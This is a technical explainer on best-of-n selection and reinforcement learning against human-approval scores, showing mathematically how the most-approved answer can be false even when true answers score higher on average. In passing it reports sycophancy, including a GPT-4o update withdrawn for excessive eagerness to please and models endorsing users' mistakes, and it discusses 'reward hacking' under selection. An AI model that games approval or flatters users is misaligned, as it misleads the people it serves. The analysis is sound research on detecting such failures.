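# Selecting the most-approved answer when true answers are only slightly better liked on average

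## What is being selected, and what is a small truth edge?

Large language models write answers by sampling. At each step the model assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text and the software draws one at random, so the same question can get a true answer one time and a false one the next. Developers therefore draw many answers and favour the good ones, either when the model is answering a question or during training. When a machine can check the result, such as by running tests on a program, they can favour correct answers directly. Most questions can't be checked this way, so developers use human approval instead.

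Even if people like true answers slightly better than false ones on average, the best-liked of several answers may not be more likely to be true than one picked at random, and its chance of being true may not rise as the number of answers grows. This is partly because "slightly better on average" can describe quite different situations.

### How approval becomes a score

One of the two main ways raters express approval is by rating a single answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point scale that runs from incorrect or unhelpful to correct, clear and notably helpful. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat product collect a cruder rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company added a training signal based on those buttons to an April 2025 update of its GPT-4o model, then began withdrawing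 the update three days after launch because the model had become too eager to please.

The more common practice is pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Some forms also record how strongly the rater prefers it, but developers usually keep only the winner. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but, according to Lambert, dropped it for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

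A comparison shows only that a rater preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong. Raters also respond to how an answer is expressed, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that they may reward confidence even in a wrong answer.

People cannot rate every answer a model might produce, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will approve of. They typically take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. That number, or the number a human rater gives, is the answer's approval score.

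To get from comparisons to numbers, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being picked. A lead of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 55% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. A large gap in score reflects how consistently raters pick one answer over the other, not how strongly they prefer it, so if nearly everyone slightly prefers A, A scores much higher.

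This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a question doesn't change any predicted choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) concludes more generally that comparisons can identify only score differences. So if raters only compare answers to the same question, we can't tell from their choices whether a score of 3 on one question is better than a score of 2 on another.

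### Two ways of using the score

Best-of-n sampling, the simpler method, draws $n$ answers from a fixed model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques, which use extra computation on each query. Developers also use a version of it to make training material, with 10 to 30 or more answers per question.

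Best-of-n selects the answer with the highest score, so its choice depends on the order of the scores, not their size. Sriraman and Block (2026) emphasize in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that any change to the scores that preserves their order leaves the winner unchanged. The candidates all answer the same question, so the scores of true answers to other questions don't affect which candidate wins.

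Reinforcement learning changes the model. In OpenAI's description, the model writes responses to a prompt, each gets a rating from the reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. After many rounds, the model produces well-liked answers on the first draw.

Both methods shift the answers away from what the original model would give, and KL divergence measures the size of the shift. The table's original probabilities and scores come from a toy example in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), where a question has three possible answers. The last row gives the probabilities under best-of-four.

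| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval score | 0.016 | 0.164 | 0.820 |
| Original probability | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability under best-of-four | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

Best-of-four returns A only when all four draws are A, which has probability 0.75⁴, or 0.32. It returns C when at least one draw is C, and B in the remaining cases. C is now 3.7 times as likely as in a single draw, B 2.5 times as likely, and A less than half as likely. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the new probabilities. It comes to a little over 0.4 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. An unchanged distribution would give zero, and a model that always answered C would give about 3 nats.

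Best-of-n cannot move very far from the base model on this measure. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal, Berant and colleagues, 2024) proves that its KL divergence never exceeds $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 0.64 nats for four samples, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and in practice reaches much larger divergences.

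A reward model has learned from fairly ordinary answers, so its scores deserve less trust on text unlike anything the raters saw. According to Lambert, training without enough restraint can produce repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in a badly wrong answer. To limit this, trainers maximise the average approval score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is largest when the new model favours answers that the original model almost never gave. We call $\lambda = 1/\beta$ the strength of optimisation, so a weak penalty means a large $\lambda$. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with $\lambda$ times its score.

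### What "better on average" can mean

The most literal reading of a small truth edge is a gap in mean score, $\Delta$, which is the average score of the true answers to a question minus the average score of the false ones. Another reading is a head-to-head win rate, which is how often a rater picks the true answer when shown one true and one false answer drawn at random. A win rate above one half is not equivalent to a positive $\Delta$.

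True answers can win most of their contests against false answers and still have a lower mean score. Suppose every false answer to a question scores 0, nine in ten true answers score 0.5, and the remaining tenth are correct but so unpleasant to read that they score −6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a true answer of the common kind wins 62% of its contests and one of the unpleasant kind wins about 0.25%, so true answers win 56% overall. Their mean score is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 6, or −0.15. If every sign is reversed, the mean gap becomes +0.15 in favour of truth and the win rate falls to 44%.

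The two measures can disagree because they give different weight to lopsided contests. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that under Bradley-Terry the average score is an average of log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) plus a constant. On that scale, the fall from an even contest to near-certain defeat is twelve times as large as the rise from 50% to 62%, but in percentages it is only about four times as large. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a study of models that endorse users' mistakes, proves that the disagreement can be arbitrarily extreme. One group of answers can win 99 contests in 100 and still have the lower mean score if its rare defeats are lopsided enough.

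When raters' choices do not fit the Bradley-Terry formula, an edge among raters can change sign in the reward model, even with unlimited data. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour one pair of answers by 0.32, but the best-fitting reward model gives that pair a mean score 0.07 lower.

The mean gap $\Delta$ is a doubtful guide to what best-of-n selects. If the unpleasant true answers in the earlier example scored −1 instead of −6, they would still rank last and best-of-n would return the same answers, but $\Delta$ would rise from −0.15 to +0.35. Sriraman and Block question whether a numerical "true reward" exists at all when people only make comparisons, and they prefer to assess selection by win rates. The size of the scores does matter in reinforcement learning, because the trainer weighs them against the KL penalty, so $\Delta$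 is still relevant there.

The win rate is also a limited guide to best-of-n, because it compares one random true answer with one random false answer, while best-of-n picks the most-approved answer from many.

"On average" may also mean averaged over many questions. If true answers lead by 0.5 on seven questions in ten and trail by 0.5 on the other three, their overall edge is 0.2. But on those three questions, the typical true answer is still less approved than the typical false one, and the lead on the other seven doesn't change that.

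Pooling answers across questions can create an apparent edge. For example, nine in ten answers to an easy question might be true, with every answer scoring 2, while one in ten answers to a hard question is true, with every answer scoring 0. Across the two sets combined, true answers average 1.8 and false ones 0.2. But within each question the edge is zero, so best-of-n would do no better than chance.

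Shapira and colleagues found evidence that reversals on single questions are common, at least when the user is mistaken. They used factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief or challenges the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them all with public reward models. The answers that agreed with the user had the higher mean score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions.

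We can't assume that figure holds for questions in general, because these prompts were designed to test the pull towards agreement. The researchers also used different instructions to get the two sets of answers, and they concede that tone may explain some of the gap. Still, the false answer was better liked on a third of these questions, so it is hard to assume that an average edge for true answers holds on every question.

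### The average and the top

Even when true answers have an edge on every question, and that edge is measured accurately, it may come entirely from answers that selection will almost never return. The mean gap and the win rate count every answer, including the low-scoring ones that selection mostly discards. Best-of-ten returns an answer from the lower-scoring half only if all ten draws fall there, which happens about once in a thousand tries. With a hundred draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of the original model's answers 63% of the time.

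Whether the most-approved answer is true depends on three things, one of which is the base rate of truth, $p$, the share of the model's answers that are true before selection. Best-of-n can return only an answer the model has drawn, and *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) observes that the chance of finding any rare output depends on its original probability and the number of draws. With $p$ at 0.2, ten draws contain an average of two true answers and eight false ones, and 11% of the time they contain no true answer.

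The second quantity is the size of the truth edge, $\Delta$, which means little without the third, the spread of the scores. The spread is the standard deviation of scores among the true answers, $\sigma_T$, and among the false ones, $\sigma_F$. If both are 1 and the scores are normally distributed, an edge of $\Delta = 0.2$ means that a random true answer outscores a random false one in about 56% of pairs. This is a good example of a small edge, which is real but easily lost in the variation from one answer to the next. If the false answers vary more in appeal than the true ones, they can fill the highest scores despite their lower mean.

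The developer controls how strongly selection favors high scores through the number of samples $n$ in best-of-n and through $\lambda$ in reinforcement learning. With $n = 1$ or $\lambda = 0$ there is no selection, so the share of true answers is $p$.

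## Why can the top-rated answer be false when true answers rate higher on average?

Suppose half of a model's answers to a question are true, and every true answer scores 1. Of the false answers, 99% score 0 and 1% score 3, perhaps because they give neat, confident explanations. A random true answer outscores a random false one 99% of the time. The false answers average only 0.03, so the truth edge $\Delta$ is large, at 0.97.

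Best-of-n returns a true answer if the draws include at least one true answer and none of the false crowd-pleasers, which make up 0.5% of all answers. The chance of avoiding a crowd-pleaser $n$ times in a row is $0.995^n$. From that we subtract the chance that every draw is an ordinary false answer, which leaves

$$P(\text{true winner}) = 0.995^n - 0.495^n.$$

The chance that the top-rated answer is true is 50% with one draw, about 75% with two and 92% with four. It peaks at 96% with seven draws, then falls to 73% at 64, 50% near 139 and 8% at 512.

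Selection can fail here because every answer drawn is an ordinary false one, or because a crowd-pleasing false answer is among them. Drawing more answers makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely. The seventh draw lowers the first risk by 0.7 percentage points and raises the second by 0.5. The eighth lowers the first by only 0.4 points and again raises the second by 0.5. After that, the first risk is nearly gone, while the second keeps growing until a crowd-pleaser is almost certain to be drawn.

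Since only the order of the scores matters, best-of-n would fail exactly as often if the crowd-pleasers scored 1.01 instead of 3.

A related problem affects systems that use a yes-or-no checker instead of a score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that, with few samples, a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers performs about as well as a perfect one, because the loss is at most the number of samples, $n$, times the rate of false acceptances. The flawed score in the example above also does little harm at first. With seven draws, it returns a true answer 95.8% of the time, against 99.2% for a perfect selector. As the number of draws grows, the success rate with a yes-or-no checker levels off, because the checker can't rank the wrong answers it accepts above the right ones. The score in the example does rank them higher, so its success rate approaches zero.

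### How likely is an answer with a given score to be true?

We can treat other cases by replacing each score with its quantile $u$, the share of the model's answers to the question that score lower. If the draws are independent and there are no ties, the other $n-1$ draws all score lower than an answer at quantile $u$ with probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ draws could be the top-rated answer, so the top-rated answer's quantile has density $n u^{n-1}$. This density is flat when $n=1$ and concentrates near $u=1$ as $n$ grows.

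Now let $Q(u)$ be the share of true answers among those at quantile $u$. The share of true winners, $V_n$, is the average of $Q$ over the places where winners come from:

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du.$$

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this density to study when selection backfires. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) develops it into a method for auditing reward models. The scores affect $V_n$ only through $Q$, so one pool of scored answers, each marked true or false, is enough to estimate $V_n$ for every $n$ up to the pool's size.

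The curve $Q$ follows from Bayes' rule. If $f_T(s)$ and $f_F(s)$ are the densities of score $s$ among true and false answers, then at the quantile that corresponds to $s$

$$\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{f_T(s)}{f_F(s)}.$$

The left side is the log-odds that an answer with score $s$ is true. The first term on the right is the log-odds before the score is known. The second is the logarithm of the tail ratio, which is how many times as likely a true answer is to score $s$ as a false one. When half the answers are true, the first term is zero, and a tail ratio of 2 means that two in three answers with that score are true.

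With enough draws, $V_n$ approaches the value of $Q$ at the highest scores. If the tail ratio grows without limit as scores rise, the winner is almost always true. If the ratio settles at 1, the winner is true with probability $p$, so the extra sampling doesn't help. If the ratio shrinks to zero, the winner is almost always false. With any other limit, the probability that the winner is true levels off somewhere between 0 and 1.

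Neither $\Delta$ nor the win rate determines the ratio at the top. In the discrete example, the ratio is infinite at a score of 1, where half of all answers lie, and zero at a score of 3. Gui and colleagues point out that the usual measures of a reward model (pairwise accuracy, calibration and mean margin) have the same weakness.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROC-N-Reroll*, use the ROC curve, a standard plot of a classifier's performance. For every cut-off score, it plots the share of true answers above the cut-off against the share of false answers above it. According to the paper, the shape of this curve exactly determines the accuracy of best-of-n on a question. The slope of the curve at each cut-off is the tail ratio there. With many draws, only the part of the curve near the origin matters, where the cut-off is so high that few true or false answers exceed it.

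### When can another sample do harm?

Suppose $n$ draws have produced a current best answer and the model then draws one more. The new draw changes the outcome only if it scores higher. To jump over a given quantile $u$, it has to land above $u$, which has probability $1-u$, while the current best lies below $u$, which has probability $u^n$. Adding up the rises and falls of $Q$ that the new draw may jump over gives

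$$V_{n+1}-V_n=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u),$$

where $dQ(u)$ is the change in $Q$ at $u$.

Because the weights $u^n(1-u)$ are never negative, another draw can lower the share of true winners only if $Q$ falls somewhere. The weight is largest at $u=n/(n+1)$, so the effect of the eleventh draw depends mostly on how $Q$ changes near the 91st percentile, and the effect of the 101st on changes near the 99th.

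Gui and colleagues also prove that $V_n$ cannot change direction more often than $Q$. Averaging can smooth out a dip in the middle of $Q$, but a fall at the very top eventually makes $V_n$ fall as $n$ grows. In the discrete example, $Q$ is 0 for the lowest 49.5% of answers, 1 for the next 50%, and 0 again for the top 0.5%. It rises once and falls once, and so does the success rate of best-of-n.

Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the best-of-n curve has at most one turn for any bounded true quality. This is too broad. If one true answer in 5,000 scores 5 in the discrete example, the share of true winners under best-of-n still peaks at 96% with seven draws and then falls to about 9% near 800 draws. But then the rare answers that score 5 start to appear, and the share climbs back to 63% at 10,000 draws and 99% at 50,000, so the curve turns twice. The proof mistakenly applies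 a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with $n$. The claim does hold when $Q$ has at most one turn.

Averaging over questions can also add peaks to the accuracy curve. If accuracy is highest with a few draws on easy questions and with many draws on hard ones, the averaged curve may have two peaks even though each question's curve has only one.

The location of a reward model's defect in the ranking determines how many draws it takes for the defect to matter. Suppose two reward models give the same $Q$ except among the top fraction $\delta$ of answers. Gui and colleagues show that, with $n$ draws, the probabilities that the two models' top-rated answers are true differ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. For a defect in the top 0.5%, this bound is 3.4 percentage points at seven draws and 63 points at 200. So a defect confined to the top $\delta$ has little effect until $n$ approaches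 $1/\delta$.

This makes it hard to prove that a reward model is safe by testing it. Gui and colleagues prove that, given results up to some $n$, one can always construct another reward model that matches them as closely as desired but whose share of true winners falls back to the base rate at larger $n$. Dorner and colleagues likewise conclude that it is generally impossible to predict accuracy with many samples from accuracy with few. A developer who tested the discrete example with up to seven draws would see only improvement.

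### Normal scores with unequal spreads

The discrete example relies on a small group of exceptionally popular false answers. But false answers can also win without such a group, just because they vary more in appeal than true answers do.

Suppose half the answers are true, and the scores of both true and false answers are normally distributed. False answers have mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma_F=1.2$, and true answers have mean 0.3 and standard deviation $\sigma_T=1$. The truth edge is therefore 0.3, and a random true answer outscores a random false one 58% of the time. The table shows how this comparison changes at higher scores.

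| Score | Answers scoring higher | Tail ratio | Share true at this score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 1.15 | 53% |
| 1 | 22% | 1.33 | 57% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1.13 | 53% |
| 2.35 | 2.3% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.48% | 0.71 | 42% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.33 | 25% |

An answer is most likely to be true when its score is about 1, which is good but not exceptional. Above 2.35, it is more likely to be false than true. The same holds below about −0.4, but best-of-n seldom returns an answer that low unless $n$ is very small.

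The next table shows how often the top-rated answer is true in this case and in two others with the same edge of 0.3, one with equal spreads and one with the spreads swapped.

| Draws ($n$) | False answers vary more ($\sigma_T=1$, $\sigma_F=1.2$) | Equal spreads ($\sigma_T=\sigma_F=1$) | True answers vary more ($\sigma_T=1.2$, $\sigma_F=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 54% | 54% | 54% |
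| 4 | 54% | 58% | 59% |
| 8 | 53% | 61% | 66% |
| 16 | 51% | 63% | 72% |
| 64 | 45% | 67% | 83% |
| 512 | 33% | 72% | 93% |

When the ratings of false answers vary more than those of true answers, selection barely helps even at its best. The share of winning answers that are true peaks at about 54.5% with three or four draws and falls back to 50% at around twenty. It then keeps falling, but slowly, and would reach 10% only after on the order of 100,000 draws.

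True answers have the same average rating advantage in all three cases. The cases are almost indistinguishable with two draws, but range from 33% to 93% with 512.

To see why the spread wins in the end, look at the logarithm of the tail ratio. If we measure scores from the mean of the false answers, it is

$$\ln\frac{f_T(s)}{f_F(s)} = c+\frac{\Delta}{\sigma_T^2}\,s-\frac12\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_T^2}-\frac{1}{\sigma_F^2}\right)s^2,$$

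where $c$ does not depend on the score. The edge $\Delta$ multiplies $s$, while the difference in spread multiplies $s^2$. In the example the formula becomes roughly $0.14+0.30s-0.15s^2$. At a score of 1, the edge adds 0.30 to the log-odds and the difference in spread takes away 0.15. At a score of 2 the two cancel, and only the constant keeps true answers ahead. At 4, the edge adds 1.2 and the difference in spread takes away 2.4.

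The density of a normal curve at distance $d$ from the mean is proportional to $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$. Moving the mean by a small amount $\Delta$ changes $d^2$ by about $2\Delta d$, which grows in proportion to $d$. Changing $\sigma$ rescales $d^2$, so its effect on the exponent grows in proportion to $d^2$. Above some score, the difference in spread therefore matters more than the difference in means. This holds for any difference in means and any difference in spread, however small.

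If the spreads are equal, the $s^2$ term vanishes and the log-odds rise steadily with the score. $Q$ then never falls, so more draws always help, but slowly. In the equal-spread column, raising $n$ from 64 to 512 adds only five percentage points. For normal scores of this kind, Gui and colleagues show that the share of false winners falls more slowly than any power of $1/n$.

Gui and colleagues also simulated answers that differ in quality by degrees instead of being true or false. Each score was the answer's quality plus a normally distributed error whose size depended on that quality. They tried six levels of correlation between score and quality, with up to 512 draws. More draws helped at all six levels when the best answers had the largest errors, but when the worst answers did, the selected answer's quality eventually fell at four of the six. In the worst case, it dropped 1.94 standard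 deviations from its peak and ended below what a random choice would have given. At one of those four levels, the score still put 83% of pairs in the right order.

This simulation is based on the researchers' assumptions, so we can't use it to estimate how often real reward models behave this way. It confirms that a reward model can have high pairwise accuracy and still produce a bad outcome, even if every error is normally distributed.

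### A contest between two maxima

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) derive the same result differently in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They use an observation from *Majority of the Bests* (2025) that best-of-n returns a true answer exactly when the highest-scoring true answer in the sample outscores the highest-scoring false one. A large sample contains about $np$ true answers and $n(1-p)$ false ones, so the outcome depends on how fast each group's highest score rises as the group grows.

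When $n$ is large, the highest of $n$ normally distributed scores lies near the mean plus $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations. That factor is about 2.1 for ten draws, 3.0 for a hundred and 3.7 for a thousand. The best true answer therefore scores roughly $\Delta+\sigma_T\sqrt{2\ln n}$ and the best false one roughly $\sigma_F\sqrt{2\ln n}$. If false answers have the wider spread, they gain $(\sigma_F-\sigma_T)\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which grows with $n$ while $\Delta$ stays fixed. With $\sigma_T=1$, $\sigma_F=1.2$ and $\Delta=0.3$, that gain is about 0.6 at a hundred draws, twice the true answers' average advantage.

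Yano and colleagues use extreme value theory, a set of general results about maxima, to extend this argument to most continuous distributions. As $n$ grows, the success rate goes to 1 if true answers dominate the top ratings, goes to 0 if false answers do, and stays in between if neither group does. With normal scores, the third case requires both groups to have the same mean and the same spread, so in practice the success rate goes to 0 or 1.

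The other end of the curve is simpler. Let $w$ be the head-to-head win rate of true answers. Two draws are both true with probability $p^2$. They contain one of each with probability $2p(1-p)$, and then the true answer wins with probability $w$. Subtracting $p$, the success rate for one draw, gives

$$V_2-V_1=p(1-p)(2w-1).$$

Going from one draw to two therefore helps exactly when true answers win more than half of their contests. With very many draws, the result depends on the upper tails. Combining the win rate with the upper tails gives the four phases that Yano and colleagues describe. The examples in the table all have $p=0.5$ and spreads of 1 and 1.2.

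| Effect of a second draw | Result with very many draws | Typical course | Example | Share true at $n=4$ and $n=512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | Almost all winners true | Rises throughout | $\Delta=0.3$, true answers vary more | 59%, 93% |
| Hurts | Almost all winners true | Falls, then recovers | $\Delta=-0.3$, true answers vary more | 46%, 67% |
| Helps | Almost all winners false | Rises, then falls | $\Delta=0.3$, false answers vary more | 54%, 33% |
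| Hurts | Almost all winners false | Falls throughout | $\Delta=-0.3$, false answers vary more | 41%, 7% |

Khalaf and colleagues listed the same four courses a year earlier. They call it "reward grokking" when selection hurts before it helps, and "reward hacking" when it helps before it hurts.

For normal scores the list is complete, because $Q$ then has at most one turning point. For other distributions, the two ends of the curve don't determine its shape in the middle. The discrete example with a few excellent true answers belongs in the first row, since a second draw helps and the success rate eventually approaches 100%, but the rate drops to 9% in between.

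### What the crossover formula locates

Setting the two approximate maxima equal gives a formula for the number of draws at which false answers catch up:

$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2(\sigma_F-\sigma_T)^2}\right).$$

The top-rated answer can be false even when true answers have the higher mean rating, because false answers' ratings may be more spread out. With enough answers, the larger spread outweighs the lower mean, and the highest rating is more likely to belong to a false answer. Suppose ratings are normally distributed, true answers average 0.3 higher, and the standard deviations are 1 for true answers and 1.2 for false ones. The highest of $n$ ratings is roughly the mean plus $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations, so the best false answer overtakes the best true one at about $n = e^{1.125}$, or 3 answers of each kind. This is only a rough estimate, since the approximation is inaccurate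 for small $n$.

This happens to match the best number of draws in the example, which is three or four. Yano and colleagues also report good agreement between $n^*$ and the best $n$ in simulations with normal scores, but they caution that the formula gives roughly where the maxima cross, not the exact optimum. The two can differ widely after a small change to the example. If we double the edge to 0.6 and leave the spreads alone, $n^*$ rises to 90, but the best number of draws is only about 12. The share of winners that are true is 63% at 12 draws and 59% at 90.

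True and false winners become equally common only at a number of draws well above $n^*$. With an edge of 0.3, this happens at around twenty draws, while $n^*$ is three. With an edge of 0.6, it takes more than a thousand draws, while $n^*$ is 90. The difference arises because $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ overstates the average highest value in a small sample. For three draws it gives 1.48 standard deviations, but the highest of three normal draws averages only 0.85.

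A more careful calculation does find the point of balance. The highest ratings among the true and false answers are equal when each lies $\Delta/(\sigma_F-\sigma_T)$ standard deviations above its own group's mean, which is 1.5 in the original example. A group of ten normal draws has an even chance of containing one at least that high. The balance point is therefore ten true answers and ten false ones, or twenty in total, which agrees with the exact result.

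The formula also leaves out the base rate $p$, even though the larger group of answers, true or false, has more chances to produce a high score. So $n^*$ is at best a rough guide to the scale of the turning point, and anyone using it as a stopping rule has to allow for this imprecision.

The formula shows that the crossover $n^*$ is very sensitive to the difference in spread. With an edge of 0.3, the crossover is 3 when the difference in spread is 0.2, 90 when it is 0.1, and 66 million when it is 0.05. Two reward models with almost the same means and spreads can therefore behave quite differently at the same $n$. A slight error in measuring the spreads also makes the estimate of $n^*$ nearly useless.

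### When true answers vary more

If true answers have both the higher mean and the larger spread, every extra draw helps. $Q$ then falls across the lowest scores and rises after that, so if $V_n$ changed direction, it would also have to fall first and then rise. But $V_n$ rises at the second draw, so it never falls. When true answers have a mean 0.3 higher and a spread of 1.2, against 1 for false answers, the share of true winners reaches 83% at 64 draws, compared with 67% when the spreads are equal.

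A larger spread in the ratings of true answers can make up for a lower average. Suppose true answers average 0.3 less than false ones but have a spread of 1.2 against 1. Selection at first lowers the share of true winners, from 50% to about 46% at four draws. The share recovers to 49% at sixteen draws and reaches 55% at 64 and 67% at 512. A developer who tried only eight draws would conclude that the approval score works against the truth, which is correct at eight draws but not at 64.

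Yano and colleagues report that false answers had a wider spread of scores than true ones under most of the reward models they tested, so the favourable case, in which true answers have the wider spread, may be the less common one.

The standard deviation is a reliable guide here only because a normal curve is symmetric. It counts variation at the bottom of the range as much as variation at the top, but selection depends mostly on the top. If one true answer in a hundred in the discrete example is so badly written that it scores −10, the standard deviation of the true answers rises from zero to 1.09. That is more than three times the standard deviation of the false answers, and the true answers still have a far higher mean. But only the false crowd-pleasers get the highest scores, so best-of-n with 512 draws still returns a true answer only 8% of the time.

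## What if false answers simply outnumber true ones?

In most of the examples so far, half of the model's answers were true. On a hard question, the share may be much lower. To isolate the effect of this share, suppose true and false answers have the same spread of scores, but only one answer in ten is true.

The base rate $p$ affects the log-odds that an answer with a given score is true only through the term $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is the same at every score. This term is 0 when $p=0.5$, −2.2 when $p=0.1$ and −4.6 when $p=0.01$. A lower base rate therefore reduces the log-odds by the same amount at every score, without changing where they rise or fall. If the tail ratio rises with the score, the answer chosen by best-of-n is still more likely to be true than one picked at random, however low the base rate is.

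So a shortage of true answers doesn't by itself make selection favor false ones, but it can mean that most winners are false. Whether drawing enough answers can overcome the shortage depends on whether the tail ratio grows without limit.

### Three tail shapes

Let $p=0.1$, with false answers averaging 0, true answers averaging 0.3, and both having a standard deviation of 1.

If the scores are normally distributed, each extra point of score adds 0.3 to the log-odds that an answer is true. Those log-odds start at −2.2, so an answer is as likely to be true as false only at a score near 7.5. About one answer in 14 trillion scores higher than that, and best-of-n takes around $10^{13}$ draws before its winner is as likely to be true as false. If true answers scored 1 point higher on average instead of 0.3, the odds would be even at a score of 2.7, and about 90 draws would be enough.

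A Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at its mean and falls off exponentially on both sides, so it produces more extreme scores than a normal one. For any score above 0.3, a true answer is 1.53 times as likely as a false one to receive it. The odds that the selected answer is true therefore rise from 1:9 to 1.53:9, a probability of 14.5%, and go no higher, however high the score. For even odds, true answers would have to score about 1.55 standard deviations higher than false ones on average.

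A power-law tail, such as that of Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, falls off more slowly still. With the distribution rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, doubling a high score divides the density by about 16. The share of true answers peaks at 16.8% at a score of about 1.2, then falls to 13% at a score of 4 and 11.4% at a score of 8, because an average advantage of 0.3 matters less and less when very high scores are fairly common.

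The table shows how often the top-rated answer is true.

| Draws ($n$) | Normal | Laplace | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 14.7% | 14.5% | 15.5% |
| 100 | 18.7% | 14.5% | 13.8% |
| 1,000 | 22.2% | 14.5% | 11.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% | 14.5% | 10.2% |

With ten draws, the three cases give almost the same results, though the power law does slightly better. In the normal case, the winner becomes almost certain to be true as the number of draws grows without limit, but with a thousand draws more than three-quarters of winners are still false.

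### Why the tail decides the limit

Gui and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all three cases. They treat a score as the answer's true quality plus a random error. In our setting, a true answer starts $\Delta$ ahead of a false one, so to reach the same score $s$ a false answer needs an error of $s$ and a true answer only $s-\Delta$. Let $\psi(t)$ be the rate at which the logarithm of the error's density falls at $t$. Then

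$$\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+\int_{s-\Delta}^{s}\psi(t)\,dt.$$

The integral measures how much less likely the larger error is. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, $\psi(t)=t$, so a gap of $\Delta$ becomes stronger evidence as scores rise. For Laplace errors, $\psi$ is constant for $t>0$, so the evidence stays the same once both errors are positive. For power-law errors, $\psi$ shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so a very high score is almost no evidence of whether the answer is true.

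The theorem depends on the limit of $\psi$ at very high scores. If $\psi$ grows without bound, the share of true winners approaches 100%. If it settles at a positive number $c$, selection can multiply the odds of truth by at most $e^{c\Delta}$. If it falls to zero, the share of true winners returns to the base rate.

This result assumes that the error is independent of truth, so the scores of true and false answers have the same distribution apart from a shift in the mean. That rules out unequal spreads, which can drive the share of true winners to zero even when all scores are normally distributed. It also rules out a reward model that overrates one particular kind of false answer. Independence is a strong assumption about real reward models, so the theorem is most useful for showing the effect of a low base rate alone.

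Under the same assumption, Gui and colleagues also show that more draws never lower the share of true winners if the error's density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace errors meet this condition. For any other error distribution, they show that there is some pair of quality levels for which, over some range, a higher score makes the higher quality level less likely.

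A heavy tail can take many draws to matter. In the simulations by Gui and colleagues, quality rose and then fell for Student's t errors with between 2.5 and 6 degrees of freedom ($\nu$), at every level of correlation. With 30 degrees of freedom it was still rising at 512 draws, although the theorem implies that it must eventually fall. The advantage over a random choice shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/\nu}$, where $n$ is the number of draws. At 512 draws that factor is 0.08 for $\nu=2.5$ but still 0.81 for $\nu=30$. A developer drawing a few hundred answers could therefore safely treat errors with 30 degrees of freedom as normal. Heavy tails cause a different problem when a KL penalty limits the optimisation.

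### Approval with a ceiling

Many forms of approval have no tail at all. A thumbs-up or a pass is the highest mark available, so many answers tie for first place and the system has to choose among them at random. Let $h$ be the chance that a true answer to a question wins approval and $f$ the chance that a false one does. The share of approved answers that are true is then

$$\frac{p\,h}{p\,h+(1-p)\,f}.$$

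With $p=0.1$, $h=0.8$ and $f=0.4$, the share of approved answers that are true is $0.08/0.44$, or 18%, even though true answers are twice as likely as false ones to be approved.

Drawing more answers makes it more likely that at least one is approved, but does not change the 18%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives an exact formula for a system that returns a random approved answer, or nothing if there is none. If $A$ is the share of all answers that win approval, here 0.44, the chance of returning a true answer after $n$ draws is

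$$\frac{p\,h}{A}\left(1-(1-A)^n\right).$$

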